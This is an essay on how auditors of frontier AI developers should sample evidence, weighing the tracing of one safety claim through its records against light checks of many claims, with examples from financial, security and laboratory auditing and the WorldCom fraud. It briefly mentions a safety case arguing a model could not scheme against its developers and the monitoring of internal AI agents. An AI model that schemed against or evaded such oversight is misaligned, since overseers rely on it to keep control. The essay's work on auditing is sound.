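# Tracing One Claim or Checking Many: How Auditors of Frontier AI Developers Should Sample Evidence

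## What auditors of AI developers examine, and the choice between depth and breadth

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer, an outside organisation checks whether the company's statements about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed this definition of an audit, on the condition that the auditor has "deep, secure access to non-public information". An outsider without such access can test the public product and read the published documents, but cannot see the records behind them.

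The definition covers two activities, verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is as stated, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. The choice between depth and breadth arises mostly in verification. A claim is a statement about safety or security that evidence could show to be true or false. Each claim has records behind it, and the auditor has to decide which claims' records to read and how much of them.

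Testing a model is a narrower job than auditing its developer. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute runs automated question sets, sets the model multi-step tasks, has experts probe it by hand, and compares how people perform with and without its help. The institute calls the result a "snapshot" of one system and considers the science too young to certify anything as safe. A tester learns what one version of a model did under certain conditions, but an auditor also wants to know whether the company released that version, who read the result before release, and whether staff were already using a less restricted version internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that much of the risk depends as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on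 the model itself, and that some of it arises long before release.

Brundage and colleagues call the corresponding mistake an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about a whole company drawn from a correct finding about one part of it. An auditor might establish that the flagship product is well controlled and miss a riskier internal tool. The same confusion occurs outside frontier AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published AI audits, describes researchers who said they were auditing melanoma classification systems but measured only the model, using metrics such as sensitivity.

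Outside evaluators of frontier AI have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) from GovAI, an AI governance research group. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, though they counted one review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four grades. Access widened in autumn 2026, after the heads of several companies committed to hosting outside evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked that these evaluators examine companies' training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices as well as their systems. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for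 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic said it was giving this access because it cannot publish all the relevant evidence, some of which would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

Auditors with employee-like access can see far more records than a small team can read, and their time is expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that even a limited audit of a few weeks to a few months could cost $300,000 to $600,000. So auditors sample, as they do in other fields. In *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021), Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, requires its assessors to end each site visit by warning that undetected faults may remain, because they have looked at only a sample.

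### One claim and its six links

In a hypothetical example, a developer announces that its new model stays below the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The AI Security Institute uses "capability threshold" to mean a specific, testable ability that would indicate potentially severe risk and should trigger some action once a model has it. The company set the line at 50 solved tasks out of 100 and reports that the model solved 31. The announcement rests on six artefacts, or records, which together make up its evidence chain.

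| Link | What the auditor would look at | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold definition | The document that fixes the tasks and the score that counts as dangerous | The company moved the line after seeing results, or the tasks are a poor stand-in for real attacks |
| Reported score | The published figure of 31 | The company ran the test five times and printed the lowest result |
| Test transcripts | The full record of what the model did on each task | The automatic grader marked solved tasks as failures |
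| Test configuration | The prompts, tools, time limits and safeguards in force during the test | Safeguards made the model refuse, so the low score hides the ability |
| Identity of the model tested | The record tying the transcripts to one saved version of the model | Staff tested an earlier version and released a stronger one |
| Release decision record | The sign-off showing who approved release, when, and on what evidence | Managers approved release before the score existed |

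Several of these failures can happen without bad faith. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier than the final model, and it regards how similar a proxy must be as an unsolved question. A developer under the same time pressure could easily test one version and ship another. The institute also acknowledges that its methods of drawing out a model's abilities, such as better prompts and added software tools, may fall well short of what a determined attacker would manage, so a developer could honestly use a test configuration that is too weak.

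The release decision record differs a little from the rest, because the model could be below the threshold even if nobody looked at the score before release. But readers will take the announcement as explaining why the company thought release was acceptable, so a sign-off that predates the test is a serious finding.

All six are ordinary requests. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, and in the second, auditors would read samples of testing logs, rerun some of the company's own evaluations, use statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one, and review decision records.

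### The same hours, spent two ways

Suppose the developer has published 60 claims, each with six links, and the auditor has 240 hours. If a link takes four hours on average, the auditor can examine 60 of the 360 links.

In depth-first sampling, the auditor chooses a few claims and examines every link of each. Here the auditor has time for ten claims. If the hacking claim is one of them, the auditor checks when the company set the threshold, recomputes the score from the transcripts, looks for refusals and crashed tools, confirms which version of the model produced the transcripts, and reads the sign-off. In breadth-first sampling, the auditor chooses many claims and examines one or a few links of each. In the same hours, the auditor can check one link in each of the 60 claims. For the hacking claim, the auditor compares the published score of 31 with the company's internal results table,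 finds that they match, and moves on to the next claim.

Both auditors have opened one link in six. The depth-first auditor can vouch for ten claims, as far as the records allow, but has no direct evidence on the other fifty. The breadth-first auditor has checked one link for every claim and cannot vouch for any of them. Many other plans lie in between, such as checking three links for each of twenty claims.

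In practice, the work per claim is less uniform than this. Matching a score to a table may take minutes, while rerunning a test may take days. Claims also share records. A single sign-off may cover every claim about one model, so an auditor needs to read it only once. Security assessors plan for this overlap. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, a set of worked examples from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, identifies which checks apply the same method to the same object, so that assessors can gather the evidence once.

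"Breadth" can also mean checking more models or more companies. An auditor might check the same claim for every model a developer runs, including internal ones, to avoid judging the company by its best-behaved product. Or an auditor might check several companies lightly to compare them. These are different uses of the same hours, and an audit can be broad in one sense but narrow in another. For example, a survey of ten companies that looks only at their hacking tests covers few claims per company. Here, "breadth" means checking more claims by one developer, unless the text specifies models or companies. A wide sample of claims will usually cover several models anyway, since developers make claims about each.

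### Older names for the choice

Security assessors have had terms for this distinction for years. NIST's Special Publication 800-53A, a set of procedures for assessing the security and privacy controls in an organisation's systems, gives every assessment method two attributes, depth and coverage. In NIST's glossary, depth concerns "the rigor and level of detail associated with the application of the method". Coverage concerns "the scope or breadth of the assessment objects included in the assessment", meaning which types of object the assessor looks at and how many of each. The glossary defines breadth in nearly the same terms as coverage. Depth and coverage each have the same three possible values: basic, focused and comprehensive.

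NIST's worked examples, which date from an earlier revision, show that depth and coverage can be set independently. At basic depth an assessor "reviews" a document, looking for required content and obvious errors. At focused depth the assessor "studies" it, and at comprehensive depth "analyzes" it thoroughly enough to have significant grounds for confidence that it is correct, complete and consistent. The lowest level of coverage is a representative sample of objects. The next level adds specific objects that matter to the question, and the highest adds more objects beyond those. An assessor may read two documents very closely or fifty quickly, and has to choose between depth and coverage only if the budget is too small to read all fifty closely.

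NIST uses "depth" to mean how closely an assessor examines one object, which is slightly different from its meaning in depth-first sampling. An assessor could analyse the test transcripts at comprehensive depth without ever asking which model produced them.

Laboratory accreditation comes closer. Eurachem's *Guide to Quality in Analytical Chemistry* (2026), written for chemical laboratories, distinguishes two kinds of internal audit. In a horizontal audit, the auditor examines single aspects of the quality management system in detail, such as calibration, training records or reports, which helps in evaluating "the consistency of operation for a specific activity". In a vertical audit, the auditor checks in detail "that all elements associated with a particular test are implemented", typically by following one sample from sampling or receipt through to the reported result and disposal, and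 examining calibration, quality control and instruments along the way. This lets the auditor evaluate how coherently the laboratory complies with different requirements.

In laboratory terms, following the hacking claim through all six links is a vertical audit, and checking the identity of the tested model behind all 60 claims is a horizontal one. The horizontal audit is a form of breadth-first sampling in which the auditor checks the same link for every claim, though breadth-first sampling also allows a different link for each. These terms can have different meanings outside laboratories. *Horizontal vs Vertical audit* (Pereira da Cruz, 2020) uses "horizontal" for looking at an organisation by its processes and "vertical" for looking at it by its departments. Accreditors do not make laboratories choose between vertical and horizontal audits. UKAS tells applicants that its assessment will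 include both.

Writers on AI audits have no settled vocabulary for the choice between depth and breadth, and few use either label. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design built on verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. GovAI treats scope as one of seven open design questions and recommends covering at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole and, from the second of their grades upwards, to verify most or all aspects of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. Anyone who wants the case for depth or for breadth has to piece it together from the standards of older fields, proposals like these, and what assessors have done in practice. There appears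 to be no trial in which auditors applied both methods to the same AI developer and compared the results.

### What the audit is for

The better method depends on the audit's purpose, and people commission audits for at least three purposes.

One aim is to estimate how many of the company's claims are wrong. The auditor needs a random sample of claims for this, preferably a large one. A sample of ten is small. If 12 of the 60 claims were false, it would miss all 12 about 9% of the time. This favors breadth, but an auditor who checks only reported scores will miss claims that fail elsewhere, so the estimate will be too low by an unknown amount.

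Another aim is to find at least one serious error if any exists. An investor deciding whether to trust a company, or a government deciding whether to permit a release, may care about this more than about the overall error rate. The auditor then has no reason to sample at random and should check the claims where an error would do the most damage or seems most likely. How deeply to check them depends on the type of error. A quick comparison can reveal a misprinted score, but detecting a swapped model requires tracing the transcripts back to the version that produced them. Results from this kind of search do not generalise. If three of ten hand-picked claims fail, it does not follow that 30% of the company's claims are false.

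The remaining aim is deterrence, which affects the company's behavior before the auditor arrives. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect independent review may invest earlier in stronger safeguards, but they don't measure the effect. Deterrence depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be caught and what it expects would follow. A light check of every claim deters little if staff know that the auditor only compares scores, because they can keep the scores consistent and neglect the rest. Fully tracing a few claims can expose a fault at any link, but in the example each claim has only a one-in-six chance of being selected, and the deterrent weakens further if the company can predict which claims the auditor will pick.

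## The case for checking many claims lightly

A depth-first auditor who traces ten of 60 claims never examines the other fifty. Different teams are responsible for different claims, and the people who measure a model's hacking ability are probably not the people who protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or decide which staff may use it. Careful work by one team is therefore only weak evidence of careful work by another. Ten claims are unlikely to cover every team, model and type of risk at a large developer, and an auditor who picks the ten most prominent may well pick the ones the company prepared best.

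The worst problem may also lie in a claim the auditor did not check. Suppose exactly one of the 60 claims is false. An auditor who picks ten at random has a one-in-six chance of including it, no matter how skilfully they trace those ten. To have a 95% chance, they would need to pick 57. At four hours a link, tracing 57 claims in full would take 1,368 hours, while checking one link in each would take 228.

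Finally, people who read an audit usually want to know about the company as a whole, and auditors who want to generalise about all of its claims need to sample from all of them. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international standard, defines sampling in financial audits as testing fewer than all the items "such that all sampling units have a chance of selection". Picking ten claims for their importance may be sensible, but it doesn't meet that condition, because the less important claims have no chance of being selected.

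### Four ways to misjudge a company from one part of it

Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of abstraction error, the first of which they call portfolio blindness. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, versions adapted for individual customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In the hacking example, the auditor might confirm that the public model solved 31 tasks without examining the internal version staff use, which has fewer safeguards and would solve 55.

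Configuration drift occurs when the auditor examines the right model in a set-up that no longer matches the one in use. A company can change how a model behaves by giving it a new tool, relaxing a filter or routing some users' requests differently. If the company measured the score of 31 without web access and then switched web access on, the score is for a set-up that is no longer in use.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still do harm inside a program that chains many tool calls over a long task. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities.

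Boundary mismatch is a security problem. A company may protect its public interface with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring but leave its training systems or stored weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

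Checking more claims helps most with portfolio blindness and boundary mismatch. Even a brief look at the internal models and weight storage would show whether anyone had tested them. It helps less with configuration drift, because the auditor has to check the same thing repeatedly, and Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for this. It does almost nothing for non-compositional safety, where somebody has to test the assembled system. Their argument therefore supports a wide scope more than light checks, and their higher grades of audit require deeper access as well as wider coverage. They also warn that auditors drift towards whatever is most legible instead of what is most risky, as an auditor would by spending the whole budget comparing 60 published scores with internal tables.

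### What a clean sample can show

In attribute sampling, the auditor classes each item as right or wrong and uses the sample to judge how common the wrong ones are. Financial auditors use it mainly to test controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. Each payment without approval is a deviation. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Under its standard *AS 2315*, the auditor first sets a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations they could accept without trusting the control less. They might choose 5% or lower if the sample is their main evidence, and 10% or higher if they have other evidence.

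Discovery sampling is the special case in which the auditor expects no errors and wants a good chance of seeing at least one if errors are common. Suppose a proportion *p* of a large population is wrong. A randomly chosen item is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such items are all right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor chooses α, the largest acceptable chance of getting a clean sample by luck, and sets (1 − *p*)^*n* = α. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives

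*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to the next whole number. For α = 0.05 and *p* = 0.05, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items. If all 59 are right, the auditor has 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. In other words, if the true rate were 5% or more, a sample this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. To bring the limit down to 1%, the auditor needs 299 clean items.

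The PCAOB gives nearly the same figure without the algebra. If the tolerable rate is 5% and a sample of 60 contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. With two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that this risk is unacceptably high, even though two in 60 is 3.3%. The caution is justified because a population with a true rate of exactly 5% would produce two or fewer deviations in about 42% of such samples.

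Solving the formula for the error rate gives the highest rate that a clean sample cannot rule out, 1 − α^(1/*n*). This is about 14% for 20 clean items and about 26% for ten. These figures assume a large population, but with only 60 claims, each check covers a noticeable share of the total. An exact count of the possible samples shows that 38 clean claims out of 60 are enough for 95% confidence that fewer than three are false. With 20 clean claims, up to six of the 60 could still be false. With ten, up to 14 could be, which is nearly a quarter of the company's claims. A depth-first auditor who traces ten claims cannot report a stronger result for the company as a whole, even if all ten traces are flawless and the claims were picked at random.

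Audit standards also tell the auditor what to do when an item fails. The Financial Reporting Council requires auditors to investigate the cause, and suggests that if several errors share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may look at every item with that feature. An auditor may treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work to show that it does not affect the other items. If the auditor can't test an item, for example because the document is lost, and no suitable alternative test exists, the item counts as an error. Auditors of AI developers could adopt these rules unchanged. A company that could not produce the transcripts for a sampled claim would fail on that claim, and the auditor would need more than the company's word to treat a misreported score as an isolated slip.

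### How security auditors sample

Security assessors work under looser rules, which mostly specify what a sample must cover. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which applies to organisations that handle card payments, requires the assessor to select samples from the complete population without influence from the company. A sample of system components must include every type and combination in use, so a sample of applications must include all versions and platforms of each type. The assessor must also explain in writing why the sample is large enough and representative.

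An assessor can take a smaller sample if the company handles every item through one standardised process and the assessor has confirmed that the process works. If the company uses several processes, the sample must include items from each, and if it has no standard process, the sample must be larger. These rules would transfer well to AI developers. An auditor can infer a good deal about the rest of the dangerous-capability tests from a few results if one team runs them all with the same software, but very little if each research group uses its own scripts.

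*Is sampling allowed in PCI DSS v4.x?* explains that assessors under the card standard may test either a representative sample or the whole population. Under other guidance from the PCI Security Standards Council, they should review everything when automated tools can do so quickly and effectively. Some light checks at an AI developer can also be automated this way. A script could compare all 60 published scores with the internal results in minutes, so auditors would have no reason to sample them.

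For SOC 2 reports, accountants examine a service company's controls over areas such as security and privacy, using methods drawn more directly from financial auditing. Linford & Co, an audit firm, lists the sampling method, the sample size and the tolerable rate of deviation as the main decisions in these control tests. Many controls run too seldom for sampling formulas to matter. In a protocol for a related type of report on service companies, Ciferi sets the sample at one for an annual control and normally two for a quarterly one. A developer's decisions to release major models are about as rare, so an auditor could review all of them.

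The International Accreditation Forum's *IAF Mandatory Document for the Audit and Certification of a Management System* (2023) sets a minimum sample for certifiers of organisations with many sites. In a first audit, the certifier must visit at least the square root of the number of sites, rounded up. For the yearly follow-up, the minimum is 0.6 times the square root. The certifier picks at least a quarter of the sample at random and chooses the rest to be as different from each other as possible. A bank with 1,700 local branches would get 42 branch visits, at least 11 of them random, plus visits to its head office and to samples of its national and regional offices. The Forum closed on 1 January 2026, but *ISO/IEC 17021-1 Management Systems Documents*, a list from the American accreditor ANAB, still includes the rule.

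The square root has no obvious basis in the sampling formula. If the certifier picked all 42 branches at random and found them clean, up to about 7% of the 1,700 could still be faulty. For the same bank's 27 regional offices, the rule gives a sample of six, and if those six were clean, up to nine offices, a third of the total, could still be faulty. The forum compensates with a severe penalty: a major fault at any one site blocks the certificate for the whole organisation until the company corrects it, and the company may not drop the site from the application to avoid this.

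This practice supports only part of the case for breadth. The forum allows site sampling only where sites do very similar work, and otherwise the first audit must cover every site. The visits aren't light either, since certifiers must spend at least half the normal audit time at each sampled site. Certifiers do agree with the breadth-first auditor that a certificate for the whole organisation needs evidence from across it.

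### Two teams of hackers

The closest thing to a direct trial of breadth against depth comes from computer security. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Ziegler and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of choosing where to look for software flaws. They split 12 volunteers from US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's operations in computer networks, into two teams of six with similar experience. One team began with depth and the other with breadth. The teams swapped methods after four working days and worked for another four.

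The software came from a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers. A team using the depth-first method worked on two programs, both obvious targets because they accept network connections by default. A team using the breadth-first method could choose from about 1,000 other packages, and its leader encouraged members to pick targets they could handle in two hours and to give up quickly when stuck. Both methods relied on fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. People mostly write the harness, the code that connects the tool to the program. Nosco and colleagues then ran every harness for 24 hours in each of three trials and counted the distinct bugs.

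| Team and method | Working harnesses and bugs found |
|---|---|
| Team A, depth (first week) | 8 harnesses; 3, 2 and 3 bugs |
| Team A, breadth (second week) | 42 harnesses; 31, 23 and 40 bugs |
| Team B, breadth (first week) | 61 harnesses; 42, 49 and 40 bugs |
| Team B, depth (second week) | 12 harnesses; 4, 4 and 4 bugs |

Both teams found roughly eleven times as many bugs searching breadth-first as depth-first, and those bugs were more varied and more relevant to security. The teams found several flaws that could let a program write outside its allotted memory in each breadth-first session, and none in either depth-first session. When working depth-first, they studied one complicated component while ignoring others that might have had bugs that were easier to find, and their less experienced members ran out of useful work early in the week.

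The result is statistically weaker than it looks in the table. With the two teams combined, the *p*-value was 0.002, below the 0.020 threshold Nosco and colleagues had set, but the comparisons within each team and between the teams in the first week all had *p*-values above it, from 0.032 to 0.038. The three trials repeat only the machine's part of the work, so the human evidence still comes from two teams. Both team leaders were also investigators on the study, which Nosco and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias towards breadth.

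One objection is that a thousand programs contain more bugs than two. Nosco and colleagues agree, and reply that this is the point, because real systems do offer many targets and committing to one is seldom the easiest way to find bugs. That is a fair answer for someone happy to find bugs anywhere, but it is less convincing if the two programs matter more than the other thousand. The researchers did not score how serious each bug was, and a week may be too short for hard targets. They themselves cite Google researchers who found 26 bugs in the Safari browser over a year of work.

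The warning about rabbit holes is probably the lesson that applies best to auditing. An auditor can easily spend a week on the transcripts of one test while nobody asks whether the company has tested its internal models at all. The size of the advantage probably doesn't carry over, because "breadth" in this experiment meant a short human effort followed by 24 hours of thorough searching by a machine, and a crash is hard to miss. An auditor who checks the score of 31 against an internal table has no machine to read the transcripts overnight, unless somebody builds one, and a false claim is harder to notice than a crash.

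### Where the formulas stop working

The sampling formula has the same problem, because it assumes that an auditor who examines a wrong item will see that it is wrong. The PCAOB calls the risk of such failures nonsampling risk. An auditor can test every transaction and still miss a serious error by using the wrong procedure or failing to recognise it in the evidence.

If a light check exposes a false claim with probability *d*, the auditor sees errors at a rate of *pd* instead of *p*, and the required sample becomes ln(α) / ln(1 − *pd*). With a check that catches half of all false claims, the auditor needs 119 clean results instead of 59. If each false claim has one bad link out of six and the auditor opens one link at random, *d* is one-sixth and the auditor needs 358 clean results. Our developer has only 60 claims. If the auditor checks one random link in each and finds nothing wrong, as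 many as 16 of the claims could still be false, though this figure changes if bad links cluster in the same claims. If the auditor always compares scores and the errors are always elsewhere, *d* is zero and no sample is large enough.

Safety claims also differ far more than payments do. "The model solved 31 of 100 hacking tasks", "we encrypt our weights" and "our safety team can block a release" rest on different kinds of records, and the third may rest on hardly any. The PCAOB notes that sampling generally doesn't apply to controls that leave no documentary evidence, or to those that depend mainly on keeping duties separate. To check whether the safety team can block a release, an auditor would have to read the rules and interview people, since sampling more documents wouldn't help much.

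Even where an error rate makes sense, it may not measure what matters, because it counts every false claim equally, however serious. Three false claims in 60 is 5% whether they concern a rounding slip or a model that can help build a weapon. Financial auditors can give each pound or dollar an equal chance of selection, so that large balances come up more often, but safety claims have no comparable common unit.

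A last objection to checking many claims is that the worst problem, if it lies where nobody looked, may well involve something the company made no claim about. The PCAOB warns that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. For example, a developer that never mentions its riskiest internal model would pass a check of all 60 claims.

### Making a list of claims first

Auditors can, however, construct the population of claims they need. Before choosing a sample, the auditor would go through the developer's model documentation, risk reports, safety framework (its policy for managing severe risks) and public statements, and list each checkable claim with the model, risk and type of evidence it concerns. Part of this list already exists at companies that have published safety frameworks. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that outsiders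 assess whether a company complies with its own framework, and each commitment in the framework could become one entry on the list.

Once the auditor has the list, they can group similar claims and sample within each group. The Financial Reporting Council calls this stratification, and warns that a result for one group applies only to that group. A clean sample of test scores would therefore support a conclusion about test scores but not about security claims. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, and to sample from the rest. The auditor could therefore check all of the most serious claims, such as those about weapons or stolen weights, and take a random sample of the others.

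To find omissions, an auditor needs a second list from a different source. For example, the PCAOB suggests looking for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents instead of the sales ledger. At an AI developer, an auditor could start from the records of computing power, or from the register of saved model versions, and check which claims cover each large training run and each model in use. A model with no claims attached to it would then stand out. Brundage and colleagues write that gaps in a company's account of its own computing could reflect poor understanding of its activities or an attempt to mislead the auditor.

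Even with the list, auditors have to decide what counts as one claim. The announcement about hacking could be one entry, or six if the auditor lists the threshold, the score and the other links separately, so one bad link could count as one error in one or one in six. Auditors would have to settle this, and what counts as an error, before they start, or the final percentage will mean very little. A light check would still miss some errors, so auditors could note beside each claim the link most likely to expose a fault, check that one, and report the result as a rate of failed checks rather than a rate of false claims.

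## The case for following one claim to its sources

An auditor who matches the published score of 31 to the company's internal table has confirmed that the number was copied correctly. But if another link in the chain of evidence fails, the claim that the model stays below the danger threshold may still be false, however good the rest of the evidence is.

Suppose each of the six links has a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others. The chance that all six are sound is 0.95^6, or about 74%. Finding one link sound raises this only to 77%, because five remain unchecked. Finding three sound raises it to 86%, and finding five sound raises it to 95%. An auditor who checks one link in each of 60 claims is therefore barely more confident about any of them. The exact figures don't matter much, since real links aren't independent and real checks miss things, but they show why a depth-first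 auditor would rather finish one claim than start another.

Many faults also appear only when someone compares two records. For example, the transcripts might be complete and correctly graded, and the right manager might have signed the release record, but the transcripts might come from a model version saved on 3 March while the sign-off covers one saved on 20 March. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023), the Irish version of the international standard on audit evidence, defines the quality of evidence as its relevance and reliability. The transcripts are reliable evidence about the earlier version but may be irrelevant to the released one, and an auditor who read only the transcripts could not know that a different version was released.

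Finally, a false chain of records is harder to maintain than a single false document. Anyone with access can change a score in a results table, but to survive a full check they would also have to change the transcripts, the grader's output and the run log, and make the dates and version numbers agree throughout. Six records form 15 pairs, and every pair that shares a date, a version or a number could contain a contradiction. The forger may also need help from several teams, and someone might refuse. These obstacles make deception harder but don't rule it out. They are smaller if one team controls all six records, and a company that builds language models can easily produce plausible transcripts.

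### How financial auditors walk through a transaction

Financial auditors have a standard procedure for following a chain. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, calls it a walkthrough. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin through the company's processes and computer systems to the financial records, using the same documents and technology as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks the people who do the work what they understand the rules to be. Some questions should go beyond the chosen transaction, so that the auditor learns what other types of transaction the process handles.

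A walkthrough usually combines four activities. The PCAOB ranks them by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them work, reading the documents, and independently performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works.

The auditor would walk through the hacking score with the engineer who runs the tests, following a single task from the prompt to the model's transcript, the grader's verdict, and the total of 31. The auditor would ask what happens when a tool crashes halfway, who may rerun a task, and what staff do when a result looks odd. They would then grade the transcript themselves and check whether their grade matches the software's.

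The PCAOB considers walkthroughs "frequently" the most effective way to understand where errors could enter. They are ordinarily enough to judge a control's design, meaning whether it would work if competent people followed it. If the risk is low enough, a walkthrough might also show whether people do follow it. For a riskier control, the auditor needs more evidence that they do.

### Working down from the claim and up from the records

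Auditors can test a chain in two directions. In vouching, the auditor starts from a reported item and works down to its source to test whether the thing reported really exists or happened. In tracing, the auditor starts from the source and works up to the report. AccountingTools' *Tracing definition* recommends this particularly for testing completeness. *Specific considerations*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, explains completeness as whether everything that should have been recorded has been. People often use "tracing" for either direction, but the difference matters here because each direction finds a different type of error.

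An auditor vouching the hacking claim starts from the announcement and checks six links, all of which hold. The auditor finds the score of 31 in the internal results, opens the 100 transcripts behind it, and counts 31 solved tasks. The configuration file shows that the model had the right tools and no safeguards that would make it refuse. The version number matches the released model, the threshold document predates the test, and the manager signed the release after reading the result.

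The auditor then opens the log of the test harness, the software that runs and grades the tests, and lists every run on this model. There are five, with scores of 31, 38, 44, 47 and 52. The company published the lowest, and the highest is over the line of 50. Even careful vouching would not have revealed the other four scores, because every record beneath the published score concerns the run that produced it. The other runs have their own transcripts and configuration files, which the announcement doesn't lead to. An auditor might notice a file name ending in "run 1 of 5", but would then have to change direction to find the rest.

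The auditor can apply the same upward test to the threshold by checking earlier drafts of the document to see whether the threshold used to be lower. In each case the starting records must be complete, and it's safer if they are kept by someone other than the people who made the claim. If the harness log shows five runs but the cloud provider billed for eight, the auditor has three more to ask about.

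Omissions can also be larger than false entries. The PCAOB notes that a company can generally overstate an account by no more than the amount it recorded, but could understate it by more. Similarly, a company that falsely reports a safeguard has misled readers about that safeguard, but an unreported test could concern any danger. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A depth-first auditor who only traces claims down to their sources would have the same blind spot, even with full access to the company's files.

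### Finding the links that matter in a safety case

An announcement seldom lists the evidence it rests on, so the auditor may have to reconstruct the chain. A safety case lays out much of that chain. It divides a main claim into narrower claims and gives the reasons, assumptions and evidence for each. In the hacking example, the main claim might be that the company can release the model without extra protections against hackers. The narrower claims would be that the model solves fewer than 50 of the tasks, that a model that solves fewer than 50 would give attackers little help, and that the tested model is the released one. The auditor can ask for the records behind each narrower claim and report as a finding any claim that has no evidence behind it.

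If there isn't time for every branch, the auditor can ask how wrong each assumption would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The model solved 31 tasks and failed 69. For grading errors alone to bring it to 50, the grader must have wrongly failed at least 19 of those 69, or about 28%. An auditor could rule out an error rate that high by regrading a modest random sample. But if the model refused to attempt 25 tasks because somebody left a safeguard on, it might well have solved 19 of them without the safeguard, so the configuration deserves more attention than the grader. If the company tested the wrong version, the score of 31 is weak evidence about the released model. The threshold could be the weakest assumption. If outside experts would set it at 30, the model has already crossed it and the other records hardly matter.

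A safety case is still the company's own account of its reasoning. If its writers left out a risk, it contains no argument about that risk for the auditor to trace, so the auditor also needs to work upwards from the records.

Tracing a claim to its sources may also require two kinds of auditor. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. People who test models for dangerous abilities or try to break into a company's systems generate facts. The outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme against its developers, analysed evidence. Shlegeris suspects that outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts relevant to the risk, with the company reporting the rest. An analyst would then naturally work several steps up the "evidence tree" from whoever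 produced a given fact. Shlegeris doubts that one organisation needs to do both jobs, since the skills seem very different, and thinks it odd that writers on AI auditing, including Brundage and colleagues, so often treat them as one.

If this is right, most chains end in a record the company made. The auditor can check that the transcripts add up to 31 and match the released version, but only someone who reruns the test can check that the model behaves that way. Specialists could rerun it, but splitting the work makes it easy to miss a step. For example, the people who attack a storage system may report that they couldn't break in, and the analyst may assume that this system holds the model's weights. Somebody has to confirm that it does, and each side may think the other has done so.

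### WorldCom: following the entries to missing support

On 25 June 2002 WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, announced that it had wrongly recorded $3.852 billion of expenses as assets, which made its profits look bigger. The expenses were line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data, much of it paid to other networks. WorldCom's *Sworn Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1)*, which it gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission that month, put the misrecorded amount at between $610 million and $931 million in each of five quarters.

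The company's internal auditors had come close to finding the fraud six months earlier. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), by three directors who joined the board after the scandal, describes two audits of capital spending. During the first, in December 2001, the auditors received a chart that put $2.3 billion of spending under "Corporate", about a third of the company's total for the first three quarters. An audit manager emailed to ask which projects this covered, but the investigators could not establish what answer came back, if any. The chart was only background to an audit of spending in the field, and its final version showed $174 million for "Corporate", with a footnote that the figure excluded line costs, among other things.

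The auditors returned to capital spending in May 2002 and this time followed the entries. On 29 May a finance employee attributed a gap between two internal reports to "prepaid capacity", but claimed not to understand what that was. It was running at about $800 million a quarter. One of the auditors then found the entries in the computerised ledger. The company's controller suggested that the team spend its time elsewhere, and the chief financial officer asked for a delay. On 17 June Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, and a colleague questioned the accountant who had made one of the entries. Neither the accountant nor the next manager up knew what it was for. Cooper and her colleague then saw the controller, who said that he had no support for the entries and wasn't going to create any.

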